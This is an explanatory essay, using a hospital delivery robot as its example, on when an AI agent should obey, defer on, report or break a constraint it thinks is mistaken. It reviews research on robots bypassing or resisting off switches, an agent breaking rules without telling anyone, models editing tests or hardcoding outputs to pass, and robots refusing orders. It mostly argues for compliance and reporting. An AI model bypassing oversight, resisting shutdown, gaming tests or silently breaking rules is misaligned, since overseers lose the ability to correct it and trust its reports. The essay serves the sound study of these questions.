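To use this method, the robot has to know what the designer had in mind. The date of the rule would help, since a ban older than the new cleaning schedule can't have taken it into account. Comparable rules elsewhere would also help. *Simplifying Reward Design through Divide-and-Conquer* (2018) has designers write a separate reward for each of several environments and treats the results as observations of one intention. If the hospital's designer had closed corridors only in wings with night cleaning, that pattern would suggest water was the reason.

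Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a cautious robot would also avoid unexpected good things, such as a pot of gold, and they expect asking the designer follow-up questions to be important. They also model designers' errors as independent, so a designer who consistently overestimates the danger of wet floors would mislead the robot, however many rules it compared.

### What people avoid

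The robot can also watch what the staff do. If nurses regularly take a long detour when a short route is available, something is probably wrong with the short route.

*Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Scobee and Sastry, 2019) presents an algorithm that infers constraints from the routes people take. It starts with a model of the environment and a known reward, such as reaching a goal by a short path. It assumes that the probability of a route ξ is proportional to exp(R(ξ)), where R is the route's reward, so better routes are more common. It then finds the constraint that rules out the largest total probability of routes while allowing every route that someone actually took. The algorithm adds constraints one at a time until another would barely improve its predictions.

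The algorithm was tested on 16 volunteers who walked around an obstacle on the floor. It had learned their usual preferences from walks across the empty floor but had no information about the obstacle. It correctly inferred that people were avoiding something in the middle, but it also inferred three constraints that did not exist. In a simulated example, more demonstrations led to fewer false constraints. The algorithm also missed a real ban on one diagonal move, because that move led away from the goal, so nobody would have chosen it anyway.

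This comparison with a baseline could help in the hospital. If nurses avoided the corridor at night last year and walk through it now, something has probably changed, whatever the written rule says. In Scobee and Sastry's method, one person crossing a forbidden area rules out the constraint. That is too strict for a hospital, where a nurse might run across a wet floor in an emergency. Scobee and Sastry suggest relaxing this requirement in future work.

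With Bayes' rule, the agent can adjust its belief gradually. Suppose nurses who need to reach the other ward take the corridor 90% of the time if it is dry and 30% of the time if it is wet. Each crossing then triples the odds that the floor is dry. If the agent starts with a 5% probability that it is dry, one crossing raises that to 14%, and three crossings by nurses who decide independently raise it to 59%. A detour divides the odds by 7, because nurses take one 10% of the time when the floor is dry and 70% when it is wet, so one detour outweighs one crossing. Nurses also have better grip than the robot, so if they readily cross wet floors, their behaviour is weak evidence about the robot's risk.

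A detour can also expose an error in the agent's own model. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an agent trained in a simulator with two bridges. In the real world, a lion sits on the shorter bridge. The simulator has no lion, so the agent plans to cross there. It could learn to avoid that bridge by noticing that an expert always takes the longer one. The paper's method trains a neural network to find the constraints that best explain the difference between the expert's behaviour and the agent's. Unlike Scobee and Sastry's method, it doesn't need to know in advance how actions change the environment. If the hospital robot's sensor reads "dry" but every nurse goes round, the robot should likewise consider that its model may be missing something.

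However, people may avoid a place for reasons unrelated to danger. The nurses may take the longer route because it passes the coffee machine. *Benchmarking Constraint Inference in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) explains that many combinations of rewards and constraints can account for the same behaviour. Researchers therefore usually assume that the reward is known and look for the smallest set of constraints that fits the behaviour. If the assumed reward left out the coffee machine, the robot would wrongly infer that the shorter route is banned.

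An error in the agent's model of the environment can have the same effect. *Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) presents a method that learns constraints entirely from safe demonstrations by experts. The method first learns from these how actions change the environment. It then generates nearby behaviour that would have earned more reward, and treats it as probably forbidden because the experts didn't choose it. In simulated robot tasks, it recovered constraints better than earlier methods that learn from fixed data.

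The method assumes that the experts obey the constraint and choose nearly the best actions it allows. Zhang, Chou and Chiu also analyse how errors in the learned model distort the recovered constraints. If a robot wrongly believed the corridor was a shortcut for people, it could mistake the nurses' sensible choice of another route for obedience to a ban. The constraint it inferred would then appear to confirm the written one, although both were wrong.

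*ILCL* (2025) extends constraint inference to rules about the order of events. It learns these rules from demonstrations and tests them in new environments. In a hospital, this method might distinguish "never use the corridor" from "don't use the corridor until the floor has dried."

### Corrections that fit no hypothesis

Sometimes a person corrects the robot directly, for example by pushing it away from the corridor door. A robot that considers only "wet" and "dry" might take the push as evidence that the floor is wet. But the person may have been thinking of sleeping patients, who aren't in the robot's model.

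*Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2020) presents a way to detect this. The robot considers several hypotheses about what a person wants and estimates β for each one. β is the measure of confidence from the pedestrian model described earlier, and it is high if the hypothesis explains the person's input well. If β is low for every hypothesis, the correct explanation is probably missing from the robot's model.

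In one example, a robot arm carries a cup from a shelf to a table. Its hypotheses cover three things people may care about, which are efficient movement, the cup's distance from the table, and its distance from a laptop. A demonstration that keeps the cup close to the table gives a high β for the correct hypothesis. When a demonstration keeps the cup away from a person's body, no hypothesis explains it well, and the robot spreads its belief over all of them, with β at its lowest values. Bobu and colleagues also collected demonstrations from 12 people who guided a real arm by hand.

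For corrections during a task, the robot needs a faster calculation. It compares the person's push with the smallest push that would have had the same effect on the features in its model. The estimate of β is inversely proportional to the difference between the squares of the two forces. If someone pushes with a force of 5 units when 4.9 would have been enough, the squares differ by about 1. If 1 unit would have been enough, they differ by 24, and β is about 24 times lower. In the second case, most of the push was probably aimed at something the robot doesn't represent.

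People pushed a robot arm to keep a mug upright, a goal that was not in the robot's model. An ordinary learning robot wrongly inferred that they cared about the distance to the table and began to move erratically. A robot that estimated β largely ignored the pushes and moved smoothly.

A robot that ignores a puzzling correction avoids learning the wrong lesson from it, but the correction is still evidence that the robot's model is missing something. Bobu and colleagues suggest that a robot working with a person could stop and ask instead. For the hospital robot, a push that fits neither "wet" nor "dry" would also be a reason to trust its readings less. If the readings were only 60% accurate in this situation, three independent "dry" readings would raise the probability of a mistaken constraint to only 15%, rather than the 97.5% calculated earlier.

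The test can fail when a wrong hypothesis fits well enough. If someone pushes the robot away from the door only once, "the floor is wet" explains the push adequately, and the robot may treat any remaining mismatch as human clumsiness. Bobu and colleagues expect this to happen more often as robots consider a wider range of hypotheses. The robot would then need many varied corrections to tell that no single hypothesis fits them all.

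### Chesterton's fence

An old piece of advice on this problem comes from G. K. Chesterton's 1929 book *The Thing*. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Taking a Fence Down* reproduces the passage, in which a reformer sees no use for a fence across a road and wants to clear it away. A wiser reformer tells him to go away and think, and says he may be allowed to destroy the fence once he can explain what it is for. *On Chesterton's Fence* (2022) quotes Chesterton's reason, which is that somebody put the fence up because they thought it would do some good.

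The existence of a rule is evidence that someone knew of a danger, which is one reason to start from 5% rather than 50%. The advice also improves the agent's later evidence. While the robot doesn't know why the corridor is closed, a dry floor proves little. Once it knows the reason, it can check the timetable if the corridor was closed for night cleaning, or stop measuring the floor if it was closed because patients sleep there.

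Chesterton's advice is harder to follow when nobody remembers the reason for a rule. If a hospital kept every rule whose author had left, it would gradually accumulate rules that nobody could remove. But Chesterton only requires the reformer to find the rule's purpose, and incident reports or old timetables may reveal it even if the author is gone.

If a search finds no reason for a rule, how much that tells the agent depends on the quality of the records. Suppose 5% of old rules no longer serve any purpose. If the hospital keeps good records, and a search finds a valid reason 90% of the time when one exists, an unsuccessful search raises the probability that the rule is pointless from 5% to 34%. If the records are poor and a search succeeds only 30% of the time, the probability rises to 7%. An agent should also be wary of guessing a plausible reason, showing that it no longer holds, and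 concluding that the rule can go, because the real reason may be different.

Rules against rare events are harder still to test, because experience provides so little evidence. Suppose the robot may not park in front of a fire exit, and people need that exit in an emergency in 1% of years. There is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without an emergency, so ten quiet years would raise the probability that the rule is unnecessary from 5% to only 5.5%. It would take nearly 300 quiet years to provide as much evidence against this rule as 29 trips without a fall provide against a rule about wet corridors, and the robot could complete those trips in one night.

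Watching people doesn't solve this. Staff may leave trolleys in front of the exit every day without harm, and a program that learns constraints from their behaviour would conclude that parking them there is allowed. To judge the rule, someone would have to find out how people leave the building in a fire, or check the records of other hospitals. At the same rate, the records of 1,000 similar hospitals would contain about ten such emergencies a year.

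## When should an agent comply with a constraint it thinks is mistaken?

Suppose the hospital robot has good evidence that the corridor ban is mistaken and has to decide whether to obey it anyway. A trip through the corridor gains 5 minutes if the floor is dry. If the floor is wet, falls cost an average of 60 minutes a trip, so the robot loses 55. Let p be the robot's probability that the floor is dry. Using the corridor without permission beats complying only if

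5p − 55(1 − p) > 0,

which means that p must exceed 55/60, or 91.7%. A robot that is 90% sure the ban is mistaken should therefore still obey it. Three independent "dry" readings would be enough, since they raised the probability to 97.5% in the earlier example. But allowing for other possible reasons behind the ban reduced that figure to 78%, which is too low if those reasons matter as much as a fall.

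In general, if breaking a constraint gains G when the constraint is mistaken and loses L when it is correct, the agent should break it only if

p > L / (G + L).

If a fall could injure a patient, L would be much larger. With a gain of 5, a loss of 1,000 puts the threshold at 99.5%, and a loss of 100,000 puts it at 99.995%. An agent may never be that confident, however much evidence it collects. Suppose one robot in 1,000 has a hidden fault that makes every floor look dry, and 5% of bans like this one are mistaken. Even after a thousand "dry" readings, a robot can be at most 98.1% sure that the floor is dry, because it might be the faulty one. That meets the original threshold but not the higher ones. If the possible harm is severe enough, the robot should comply whatever its sensors show.

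The robot also has a reason to wait if the harm would be irreversible. If it stays out of the corridor tonight, it can still use it tomorrow, but it can't undo an injury. Suppose a delivery can wait until morning, when someone will check the floor. If the robot is 95% confident the floor is dry, going now is worth 2 minutes on average (4.75 − 2.75). Waiting is worth 4.75 minutes, because the robot will then go only if the floor is dry.

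### Obedience and autonomy

These calculations assume that the robot's probabilities are right. Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017), in *Should Robots be Obedient?*, studied what happens when they are and when they aren't. In their model, a person repeatedly gives a robot an order, and the robot decides each time whether to follow it. The person knows what they want but sometimes gives a poor order. The robot has to work out what they want from the orders. It values an action a in state s as

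R(s, a) = θ · φ(s, a),

where φ lists the action's features, such as how long it takes and how much noise it makes, and θ gives the weight that the person puts on each.

Milli and colleagues define the robot's obedience as the probability that it follows an order. Its autonomy advantage is the average extra reward it earns by choosing for itself:

Δ = E[R(s, robot's action) − R(s, ordered action)].

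A blindly obedient robot always has an advantage of zero. The paper proves that a robot with a correct model, which picks the best action for its average estimate of θ, never has a negative advantage. It can always choose to obey, so it disobeys only when it expects to do better. It obeys every order only if the person never makes a mistake.

In simulations with ten actions and ten features, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the best orders. When people made more mistakes, the robot could eventually improve more on their orders, but it took longer to learn from them.

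The result can reverse if the robot's list of features leaves out something the person cares about. In the simulations, robots with missing features disobeyed too often and could do worse than robots that always obeyed. For example, a hospital robot whose list includes time and falls but not patients' sleep might override an order to go the long way round, thinking it a mistake. Irrelevant extra features did much less harm. Robots that had them were more obedient but still reached the full advantage eventually. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend giving a robot too many features rather than too few.

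They also found a way for a robot to detect missing features during a trial period in which it obeys every order. The robot learns by choosing the feature weights that make the observed orders most probable. After a single order, it can nearly always find weights that make that order the best choice. If it can't, its list of features is probably incomplete.

For example, suppose three routes take 5, 10 and 15 minutes, and time is the only feature in the robot's model of what a person wants. A person who wanted a quick delivery would order the 5-minute route, and one who wanted a slow delivery would order the 15-minute route. No weight on time makes the 10-minute route the best, so a person who orders it must care about something else, perhaps avoiding the bedrooms.

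In the experiment, the trial lasted ten orders. The robot considered each order alone and counted how many it could explain. If it could explain nearly all of them, it began to use its own judgement; otherwise it kept obeying. This robot did better than one that skipped the trial when features were missing, and just as well when none were.

A written constraint differs from these orders because the designer issues it once for thousands of trips. The hospital robot could still run a similar test on all its instructions together. If it could not explain why it must avoid one lift after ten o'clock or knock at certain doors, it would have less reason to trust its explanation of the corridor ban.

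Milli and colleagues conclude that robots should eventually decide for themselves when to obey, but should err on the side of obedience for now. Their theorem supports letting robots decide only if the robot's model is correct, and the robot can't use the model itself to confirm that.

### Letting a person decide

A robot can also tell a person what it wants to do and wait for an answer. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, analyse this choice. Their robot tries to serve a person but is unsure what the person wants. It has three options:

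- act at once, which bypasses the person
- announce the plan and wait, so that the person can either allow it or switch the robot off
- switch itself off, which is worth 0

For the hospital robot, switching off corresponds to staying out of the corridor. If the robot is 90% confident that the floor is dry, entering is worth 0.9 × 5 − 0.1 × 55 = −1 minute on average, and staying out is worth 0. A night manager who knows whether the floor is dry would allow the trip only if it is, so deferring to her is worth 0.9 × 5 = 4.5 minutes on average.

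The manager doesn't have to be perfect. If she gives the wrong answer with probability e, whether the floor is wet or dry, deferring is worth

4.5(1 − e) − 5.5e = 4.5 − 10e.

This is better than staying out until she errs 45% of the time. The robot's confidence changes how much error it should tolerate.

| Robot's confidence that the floor is dry | Acting | Staying out | Deferring to someone who is never wrong | Error rate above which deferring is no longer best |
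|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | −25 | 0 | 2.5 | 8% |
| 90% | −1 | 0 | 4.5 | 45% |
| 97.5% | 3.5 | 0 | 4.9 | 22% |
| 99% | 4.4 | 0 | 4.95 | 10% |
| 99.9% | 4.94 | 0 | 4.995 | 1% |

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that if a person always decides correctly, a robot never does worse by waiting for that person's decision. Waiting is strictly better if the robot thinks its plan could be either good or bad. A robot that is certain has a reason to wait only if the person never errs. A robot that is 99.9% sure its plan is good would rather bypass a manager who is wrong 2% of the time. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone, which should not offer the child an off switch.

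The kind of error matters too. The paper assumes that people make fewer mistakes when more is at stake, and allow a plan of value U with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−U/β)),

where a larger β means a more error-prone person. With β at 10 minutes, the manager would allow a trip over a wet floor only 0.4% of the time, but a trip over a dry floor just 62% of the time. She would be wrong in about 34% of cases, nearly always by being too careful. Deferring to her would still be worth 2.8 minutes, against 1.1 for a manager who was wrong 34% of the time on wet and dry floors alike.

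Designers could make a robot more deferential by making it less sure of itself, but Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that a robot is most useful when its uncertainty matches the evidence. If it is much less certain than the evidence warrants, it can no longer tell which plans are worth proposing, and the loss of usefulness grows with the number of options. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the same trade-off between a robot that resists correction and one that asks too often to be useful.

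Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, also found that a robot must be uncertain about a person's preferences to have a reason to leave its off switch alone. Their robot learns those preferences from the person's choices. In one example, it estimates how much butter someone likes in a risotto from eight comparisons between recipes, and then more accurately from 30.

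### When the person shares the false belief

All these results depend on the person knowing something useful. If the hospital's night manager learned from the same out-of-date schedule as the designer, she would refuse every night trip, whether or not the floor was wet. Deferring to her would then be worth 0, the same as obeying the ban.

The robot may also misinterpret her refusal. Suppose it is 90% sure that the floor is dry and wrongly believes that she checks the floor and is right 95% of the time. Her refusal would reduce its confidence to 32%. The robot would have counted the designer's belief twice, once in the ban and once in her answer.

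At noon, when the floor is wet, the shared belief is dangerous because the rule allows the corridor and the manager approves the trip. If the robot is only 10% sure that the floor is dry, deferring to her is worth −49 minutes, the same as going without asking. The robot can still protect people without disobeying anyone, because a rule that allows a route seldom requires the robot to take it. An agent can therefore be more careful than a constraint that is too lax, but if a constraint is too strict, the agent has to break it to benefit from knowing better.

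Often, each side knows something the other doesn't. The robot may know the floor is dry, while the manager knows where patients are sleeping. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) extends the off-switch game to such cases. In one example, an assistant has code for deleting a user's files. The user knows which operating system version the computer runs, and the assistant knows which version the code suits. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

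| Operating system | Code for the old version | Code for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old | +3 | −5 |
| New | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks first, the user does best to refuse on the old system and agree on the new one, for an average of (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant instead runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, and the user answers as before, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. Bypassing the user is therefore sometimes best, even when the user makes no mistakes and shares the assistant's goal.

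Garber and colleagues prove that if one side knows everything relevant that the other knows, that side can make every decision without loss. But giving the user more information does not always make the assistant defer more, as they show with a second example that has three versions of the operating system and two types of code.

| Operating system | Code type A | Code type B |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | +1 | −5 |
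| 1.1 | −2 | +3 |
| 2.0 | +3 | +3 |

If the user can see only the first digit of the version, the assistant does best to always ask. The user agrees only on 2.0, for an average of 1. If the user can see the whole number, the assistant does best to run type A code without asking and ask only about type B. The user then refuses type B code on 1.0 and accepts it on the other two versions. The average rises to 4/3, but the assistant defers half as often. Because the assistant now asks only about type B, the user can infer the code type from being asked and combine it with the full version number to decide.

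These examples show that more information can reduce deference, but not that it often does. Garber and colleagues also point out that the payoffs may not capture everything people want, so the plan with the highest payoff may not be the best one. They also show that if the assistant can tell the user everything it has observed, at least one plan with the highest payoff has the assistant always defer. In the hospital, the robot's observation may be as short as "the floor is dry." If the manager believes it and combines it with what she knows about the patients, she can make the decision as well as anyone could.

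### When the agent's model is wrong

The off-switch game gives a robot a reason to defer, but the robot works out that reason from its own beliefs. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows how a programming error can remove it. (CIRL is cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, the framework behind the game, in which a robot serves a person whose goals it has to infer.)

In Carey's example, a robot can take a safe action worth 1 or a risky action worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. A person who knows which value is correct gives the robot orders. In 10% of cases, a programmer has written a plus sign instead of a minus, so the robot believes that the risky action is worth either 2 or 54. Both are better than 1, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders. In half of these cases, or 5% of all cases, the result is −50, which contributes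 −2.5 to the average. The other cases are worth at most 2 each, so the average is negative whatever the person does.

Adding an off switch that the robot may ignore doesn't help, because a faulty robot expects no benefit from being switched off. If the designers hard-wire the switch so that the robot must obey it, the person can order the safe action and shut down any robot that disobeys, which raises the average to 0.9. But a faulty robot will bypass the switch if it can.

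Carey also considers rewarding the robot for shutting down. A large reward makes even a working robot shut itself down needlessly. A reward equal to what the robot expects from carrying on makes it indifferent between the two, so any small benefit from avoiding the switch is enough to make it do so. Carey recommends a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, that works even if much of the rest of the program is wrong, and that the robot has no incentive to remove.

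The threshold of 91.7% has the same weakness. A hospital robot that wrongly assigns zero probability to the floor being wet will pass any threshold below 100%, so the test fails when it is most needed. This is a good reason to enforce important constraints outside the agent's own calculations, as a shield does. But a shield also enforces mistaken constraints, however good the agent's evidence against them.

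Carey also finds a gap in Milli and colleagues' trial period. Suppose a robot's model treats waiting beside a doorway and waiting in the doorway as a single action. Staff order it ten times to wait beside the doorway, and it correctly predicts "wait" every time. It passes the trial, starts acting on its own judgement and blocks the doorway.

In a discussion of *CIRL Corrigibility is Fragile* (2022), one of its authors replies that the framework's creators never believed it solved the problem under Carey's assumptions. The author likes the idea of a robot that asks only when it is truly uncertain, provided that its uncertainty is calibrated, so that statements it thinks are 90% likely turn out true 90% of the time. The optimiser's curse makes calibration hard for the rules an agent most wants to break.

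Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI safety researcher, raised a different objection, known as the problem of fully updated deference. An agent that defers because people know more about their goals loses that reason once it has learned all it can by watching or asking them. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) illustrates this with an AI that wants to make paperclips in people's favourite colour. People argue that it should let them switch it off, since it can't be sure of the colour. The AI asks them, learns that the colour is red, and goes ahead with red paperclips. An agent that expects to learn the answer later may also have a reason to avoid being switched off before then.

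An agent that has learned people's true goals will do what they want even after it stops deferring to them. But it can learn those goals only if they are among the possibilities it considers. The paperclip maker considered every colour of paperclip but not the possibility that people want no paperclips, so the problem is again model misspecification.

It has less force when the uncertainty is about the environment. A robot might learn exactly how the night manager weighs time against falls, but she could still know about a pipe that burst ten minutes ago when the robot doesn't. Since floors keep changing, the robot would always have some reason to consult people who see more of the building than it does.

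### Raz on authority

The legal philosopher Joseph Raz asked a similar question about people: what could justify letting someone else's decision replace one's own? In *The Problem of Authority*, he defends an answer he calls the service conception. Its main test is whether people would act on the reasons that apply to them more reliably by following an authority's directives than by following their own judgement. Himma explains in *Just cause you're smarter than me doesn't give you a right* that Raz also thinks a directive replaces some of a person's other reasons rather than simply being added to them. In the hospital, the designer has already weighed the 5 minutes against the risk of a fall. If the robot obeyed the ban only when the ban outweighed the 5 minutes, it would be redoing that weighing.

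Raz's test compares two ways of deciding over many cases, so we can apply it to the 1,000 constraints considered earlier, of which 50 were mistaken. Suppose each constraint affects one trip, with the same gain and loss as the corridor. A robot that obeys them all neither gains nor loses time. A robot that breaks a constraint after one "dry" reading gains 5 minutes on each of 45 trips and loses 55 minutes on each of 95 others, a net loss of 5,000 minutes, so by Raz's test it should obey.

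A robot that breaks a constraint only when all three independent readings are "dry" would break about 36 mistaken constraints and one correct one, for a net gain of about 130 minutes over obedience. But if all three readings share a fault, they provide no more evidence than one reading, and the robot loses 5,000 minutes. Relying on its own judgement is therefore better than obedience only if the probability of a shared fault is below about 2.5%. Because the possible loss is so much larger than the possible gain, a little doubt about the sensors is enough to favour obedience.

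A directive may replace only some of an agent's reasons for acting. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Authority* (2004) gives the example of an employee whose manager assigns a task. The employee should not refuse on the grounds that another task would be more efficient, but may still object that the task is dangerous or immoral. Similarly, the corridor ban could rule out saving 5 minutes as a reason for the robot to enter, without ruling out the needs of a patient whose heart has stopped at the far end.

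It is less clear whether an obvious mistake should also release the robot from a constraint. Raz distinguished clear mistakes from large ones. If someone adds several whole numbers and one fraction and gets a whole number, the answer is clearly wrong, even if it is off by very little. An answer that is off by thousands may look right until someone redoes the sum. Raz left open whether clearly mistaken directives are binding, but an exception for them would not defeat the purpose of authority, because people could recognize a clear mistake without repeating the authority's reasoning.

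A rule that closes the corridor "until the cleaners finish at 25:00" contains a clear mistake. The false belief about night cleaning is harder to detect, because the robot needs sensor readings, probabilities and a guess about the designer's purpose to find it. Most mistaken constraints are probably like this, so an exception for clear mistakes would seldom apply to them. An overconfident agent would also be likely to overuse the exception, because many constraints would look clearly mistaken to it.

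Other philosophers reject parts of Raz's account. Ehrenberg (2013), in *Law's Authority is not a Claim to Preemption*, disputes that the law claims to replace people's other reasons. Himma objects that knowing better doesn't give anyone a right to command. This objection matters a great deal for the freedom of citizens but much less for a delivery robot, because the hospital is responsible for what the robot does.

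### Predictability and accumulated losses

People also plan around rules, including mistaken ones. Because the robot never uses the corridor at night, nurses may start to leave spare beds there. The robot could then be right that the floor is dry and still run into a bed. The ban would now also prevent collisions, which its designer never intended, and evidence about the floor can't show whether the corridor is clear. A robot that entered whenever its confidence passed 91.7% would be hard to plan around, since nobody else can see that number.

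Staff also can't easily tell a good reason for breaking a rule from a fault. Suppose one robot in 100 is faulty and breaks the ban on half of all nights, while working robots break it on 1% of nights, always for good reasons. When staff see a robot in the corridor, there is only about a one in three chance that it is faulty. If working robots never broke the ban, every violation would reveal a fault, and staff could stop the robot at once. Unreliable agents are therefore easier to detect when reliable ones comply. The robot's calculation for a single trip omits this benefit, so the true threshold should be above 91.7%.

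The case for compliance is also stronger when many robots run the same software, because one error could send every robot into a wet corridor on the same night, whereas a nurse who misjudges a floor slips once.

But complying with the rule loses 200 minutes a night, or more than 1,200 hours a year, and any other hospital that copied the rule loses time too. If the robot carries medicines, some of the lost time may harm patients, so the comparison should include the harm from late doses as well as the harm from falls.

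The threshold of 91.7% is also too high for a decision that covers a whole year, because it is calculated as if the robot learned nothing from earlier trips. If the floor is wet, the robot would lose 600 minutes to one fall and could then go back to the long route. If the floor is dry, the hospital would save 73,000 minutes. Even a robot that thinks the ban is probably correct therefore has a strong reason to want the floor checked. That isn't a reason to check it alone, at night, with a trolley full of medicines, because the hospital only needs to settle the question once and could do so by sending a person to look.

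## When should an agent report a suspect constraint, and what should the report contain?

The hospital can send someone to look at the corridor floor only if it knows the ban is in doubt. The robot may be the only one with evidence against the ban, so it needs a way to report that evidence.

### Four responses to a suspect constraint

An agent that doubts a constraint can obey it and report the doubt, stop work and report, refuse an order and give its reasons, or break the constraint without telling anyone.

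Obeying a constraint and reporting it suits cases like the corridor, where the ban adds 5 minutes to each trip and waiting a week for an answer does little harm. It also suits a rule that is too lax. A robot that finds the corridor wet at noon can take the longer route, which the rule permits, and report the water.

Stopping makes sense when obeying the constraint might cause irreversible harm and standing still is safe. If a car like the Cruise taxi suspects someone is underneath it, it should stay where it is and call for help.

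When a robot refuses an order, it is responding to a person who can hear its reasons and answer them. Suppose a nurse sends the robot down the wet corridor at noon with a patient walking beside it. The rule allows the trip, but the robot should refuse and tell the nurse about the water, because the patient could get hurt and hasn't agreed to the risk. How quickly the robot should report also depends on who bears the harm. If the hospital is losing 5 minutes, a message in a queue is enough, but if a patient is waiting for a drug, the robot should call someone who can decide immediately.

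An agent that breaks a rule without reporting it can mislead its operator, even when the violation looks harmless. *Willful Disobedience* (2026), a paper on detecting failures in records of agents' work, gives the example of a model that must use a calculator tool but does an easy sum itself. The shortcut looks like an improvement if the answer is right, but an operator who assumes that every figure came from the calculator will look in the wrong place for the cause of an error. A robot that used the dry corridor without reporting it would save time on its own trips but leave the ban in force for every other robot. Even an emergency seldom justifies silence, since the agent can report afterwards what it did.

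### How sure an agent should be before it reports

The robot had to be 91.7% sure that the floor was dry before entering without permission. It can report with much less confidence. Suppose a member of staff needs 15 minutes to read the report and check the floor. Lifting a mistaken ban saves 200 minutes on the first night alone, so the report is worth sending if

200p > 15,

which means that p, the probability that the ban is mistaken, must exceed 7.5%. A single "dry" reading puts it at 32%. If the robot is wrong, the hospital loses a quarter of an hour and nobody falls.

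Over 30 nights, the saving would be 6,000 minutes and the threshold would drop to 0.25%. Since 5% of such bans are mistaken, this calculation implies that the robot should report even bans it has no evidence against. But it ignores that the same few people have to read every report, and that removing most rules would save far less time than removing this one.

In the earlier example, 50 of the 1,000 constraints are mistaken. If robots report after one "dry" reading, they send 140 reports, 95 of them false alarms, and the checks take 35 hours. If they wait for three independent "dry" readings, they send about 37 reports, one of them a false alarm, and the checks take about 9 hours. Waiting adds two nights of detours for each ban they report, and about 14 of the 50 mistaken bans go unreported because at least one of the three readings is wrong.

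False alarms add up when an agent has many rules. *Decision Models as Policy Gates for Coding Agents* (2026) tested models that check each action of a coding agent against 23 rules. If each rule independently raised a false alarm on 1% of actions, about 20% of actions would trigger at least one false alarm. One model interrupted 15 of 60 harmless actions when it used definitions of the rules, and 4 when it used examples.

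Staff who get two false alarms for every true one may stop reading the reports, so the robot shouldn't treat silence as consent. If staff answer only one report in ten, a week without a reply is likely whether or not the ban is mistaken.

Still, people can't find every faulty rule by reading it. *No Attack Required* (2026) examined 120 sets of instructions whose safety rules agents had broken in tests. In 46 of them, a separate model had rated every safety rule as well written. An agent that runs into a problem during a task may be the first to notice it.

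An agent also needs somewhere to send the report. Gomez (2026), in *Can escalation channels redirect reward hacking toward defect disclosure?*, gave eight models programming problems with defective tests. Several of the tests resembled mistaken constraints because they accepted only one answer where the problem allowed many. The models could cheat by editing the tests or writing the expected outputs into their code, and they did so in 23.6% of runs. When the models had a reporting tool and a written ban on cheating, the rate fell to 5.3%, and they solved about as many problems as before.

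Of the 154 reports, 153 named the real defect, but every problem in these runs had one. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often the models would have reported sound tests, the source of most false alarms in the hospital example. The instructions also told the models that reporting was always better than cheating, so the tool may not be solely responsible for the results.

### Refusing an order

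A robot that refuses an order needs a standard for what counts as a good reason. Briggs and Scheutz (2015), in *Sorry, I Can’t Do That*, propose five tests that an order to do X must pass before a robot accepts it:

1. Knowledge: does the robot know how to do X?
2. Capacity: is it physically able to do X?
3. Priority and timing: can it do X right now?
4. Social role: does its role oblige it to do X for this person?
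5. Permissibility: would doing X violate any norm?

In their demonstration, a person told a small humanoid robot at the edge of a surface to walk forward. The robot refused, explaining that there was no support ahead. The person promised to catch it and repeated the order, and the robot walked forward. Its safety rule classified walking off an edge as harmful unless the robot knew of an exception, and it accepted the promise as an exception without any check.

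Briggs and Scheutz also reserve some goals for an administrator, whom the robot must obey on matters where an ordinary supervisor has no authority. A hospital could divide authority the same way, so that a nurse could confirm that the floor is safe tonight but only the designer could lift the ban permanently.

*Towards Responsibly Non-Compliant Machines* (Slavkovik, Farrell and colleagues, 2026) builds on these tests. Its proposed agent checks whether an order is feasible, then safe, then consistent with the law and other norms, and finally efficient. Questioning every order would waste time, so one design runs the checks only when prompted by something such as a low battery or an order that interrupts another task.

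The agent must give reasons for every refusal, with evidence that fits the reason. If it can't do the task, it provides a record of what it tried. If it considers the task dangerous, it provides a safety analysis. If the order would break a norm, it explains which norm and why that norm exists. The user can then override some refusals by showing the authority to do so and accepting liability.

| Reason for refusing | Can the user override it? |
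|---|---|
| The task is not feasible | No |
| It is unsafe for the user | Yes |
| It is unsafe for the surroundings, including other people | No |
| It is unsafe for the machine | In an emergency |
| It is unethical, antisocial or illegal | Yes |
| It is inefficient | In an emergency |

Some of these answers are questionable. Slavkovik and colleagues first say that a blind person should not be able to override a robot guide dog that refuses to lead them in front of a car. They later argue that people may accept risks to themselves, and the table follows the later view. They also class a refusal to send phishing emails as ethical, so a user who accepted liability could apparently override it. But the paper protects bystanders from overrides because they haven't agreed to anything, and neither have the victims of the emails.

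The proposal also concerns orders more than standing constraints. The person who gives an order is there to discuss it, but whoever wrote a constraint may have left years ago. The agent would normally use the constraint to judge the order. Suppose a nurse standing on a dry corridor floor tells the robot to come through. The robot refuses because it believes the floor is wet and it might fall on someone, and the table gives her no override.

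She should be able to correct the robot's belief about the floor without being able to make it endanger other people. Requiring the robot to explain why the ban exists would help. If it tells her that the cleaners wash the corridor at night, she can reply that they now come at noon.

### Finding the rules that make a task impossible

A robot with dozens of rules may detect that it can't do a task but not which rules to report. *Sorry Dave, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (Raman, Lignos and colleagues, 2013) presented a system that explains such failures in plain language, using a hospital robot as the example. *Unsynthesizable Cores* (Raman and Kress-Gazit, 2014) made the explanations more precise.

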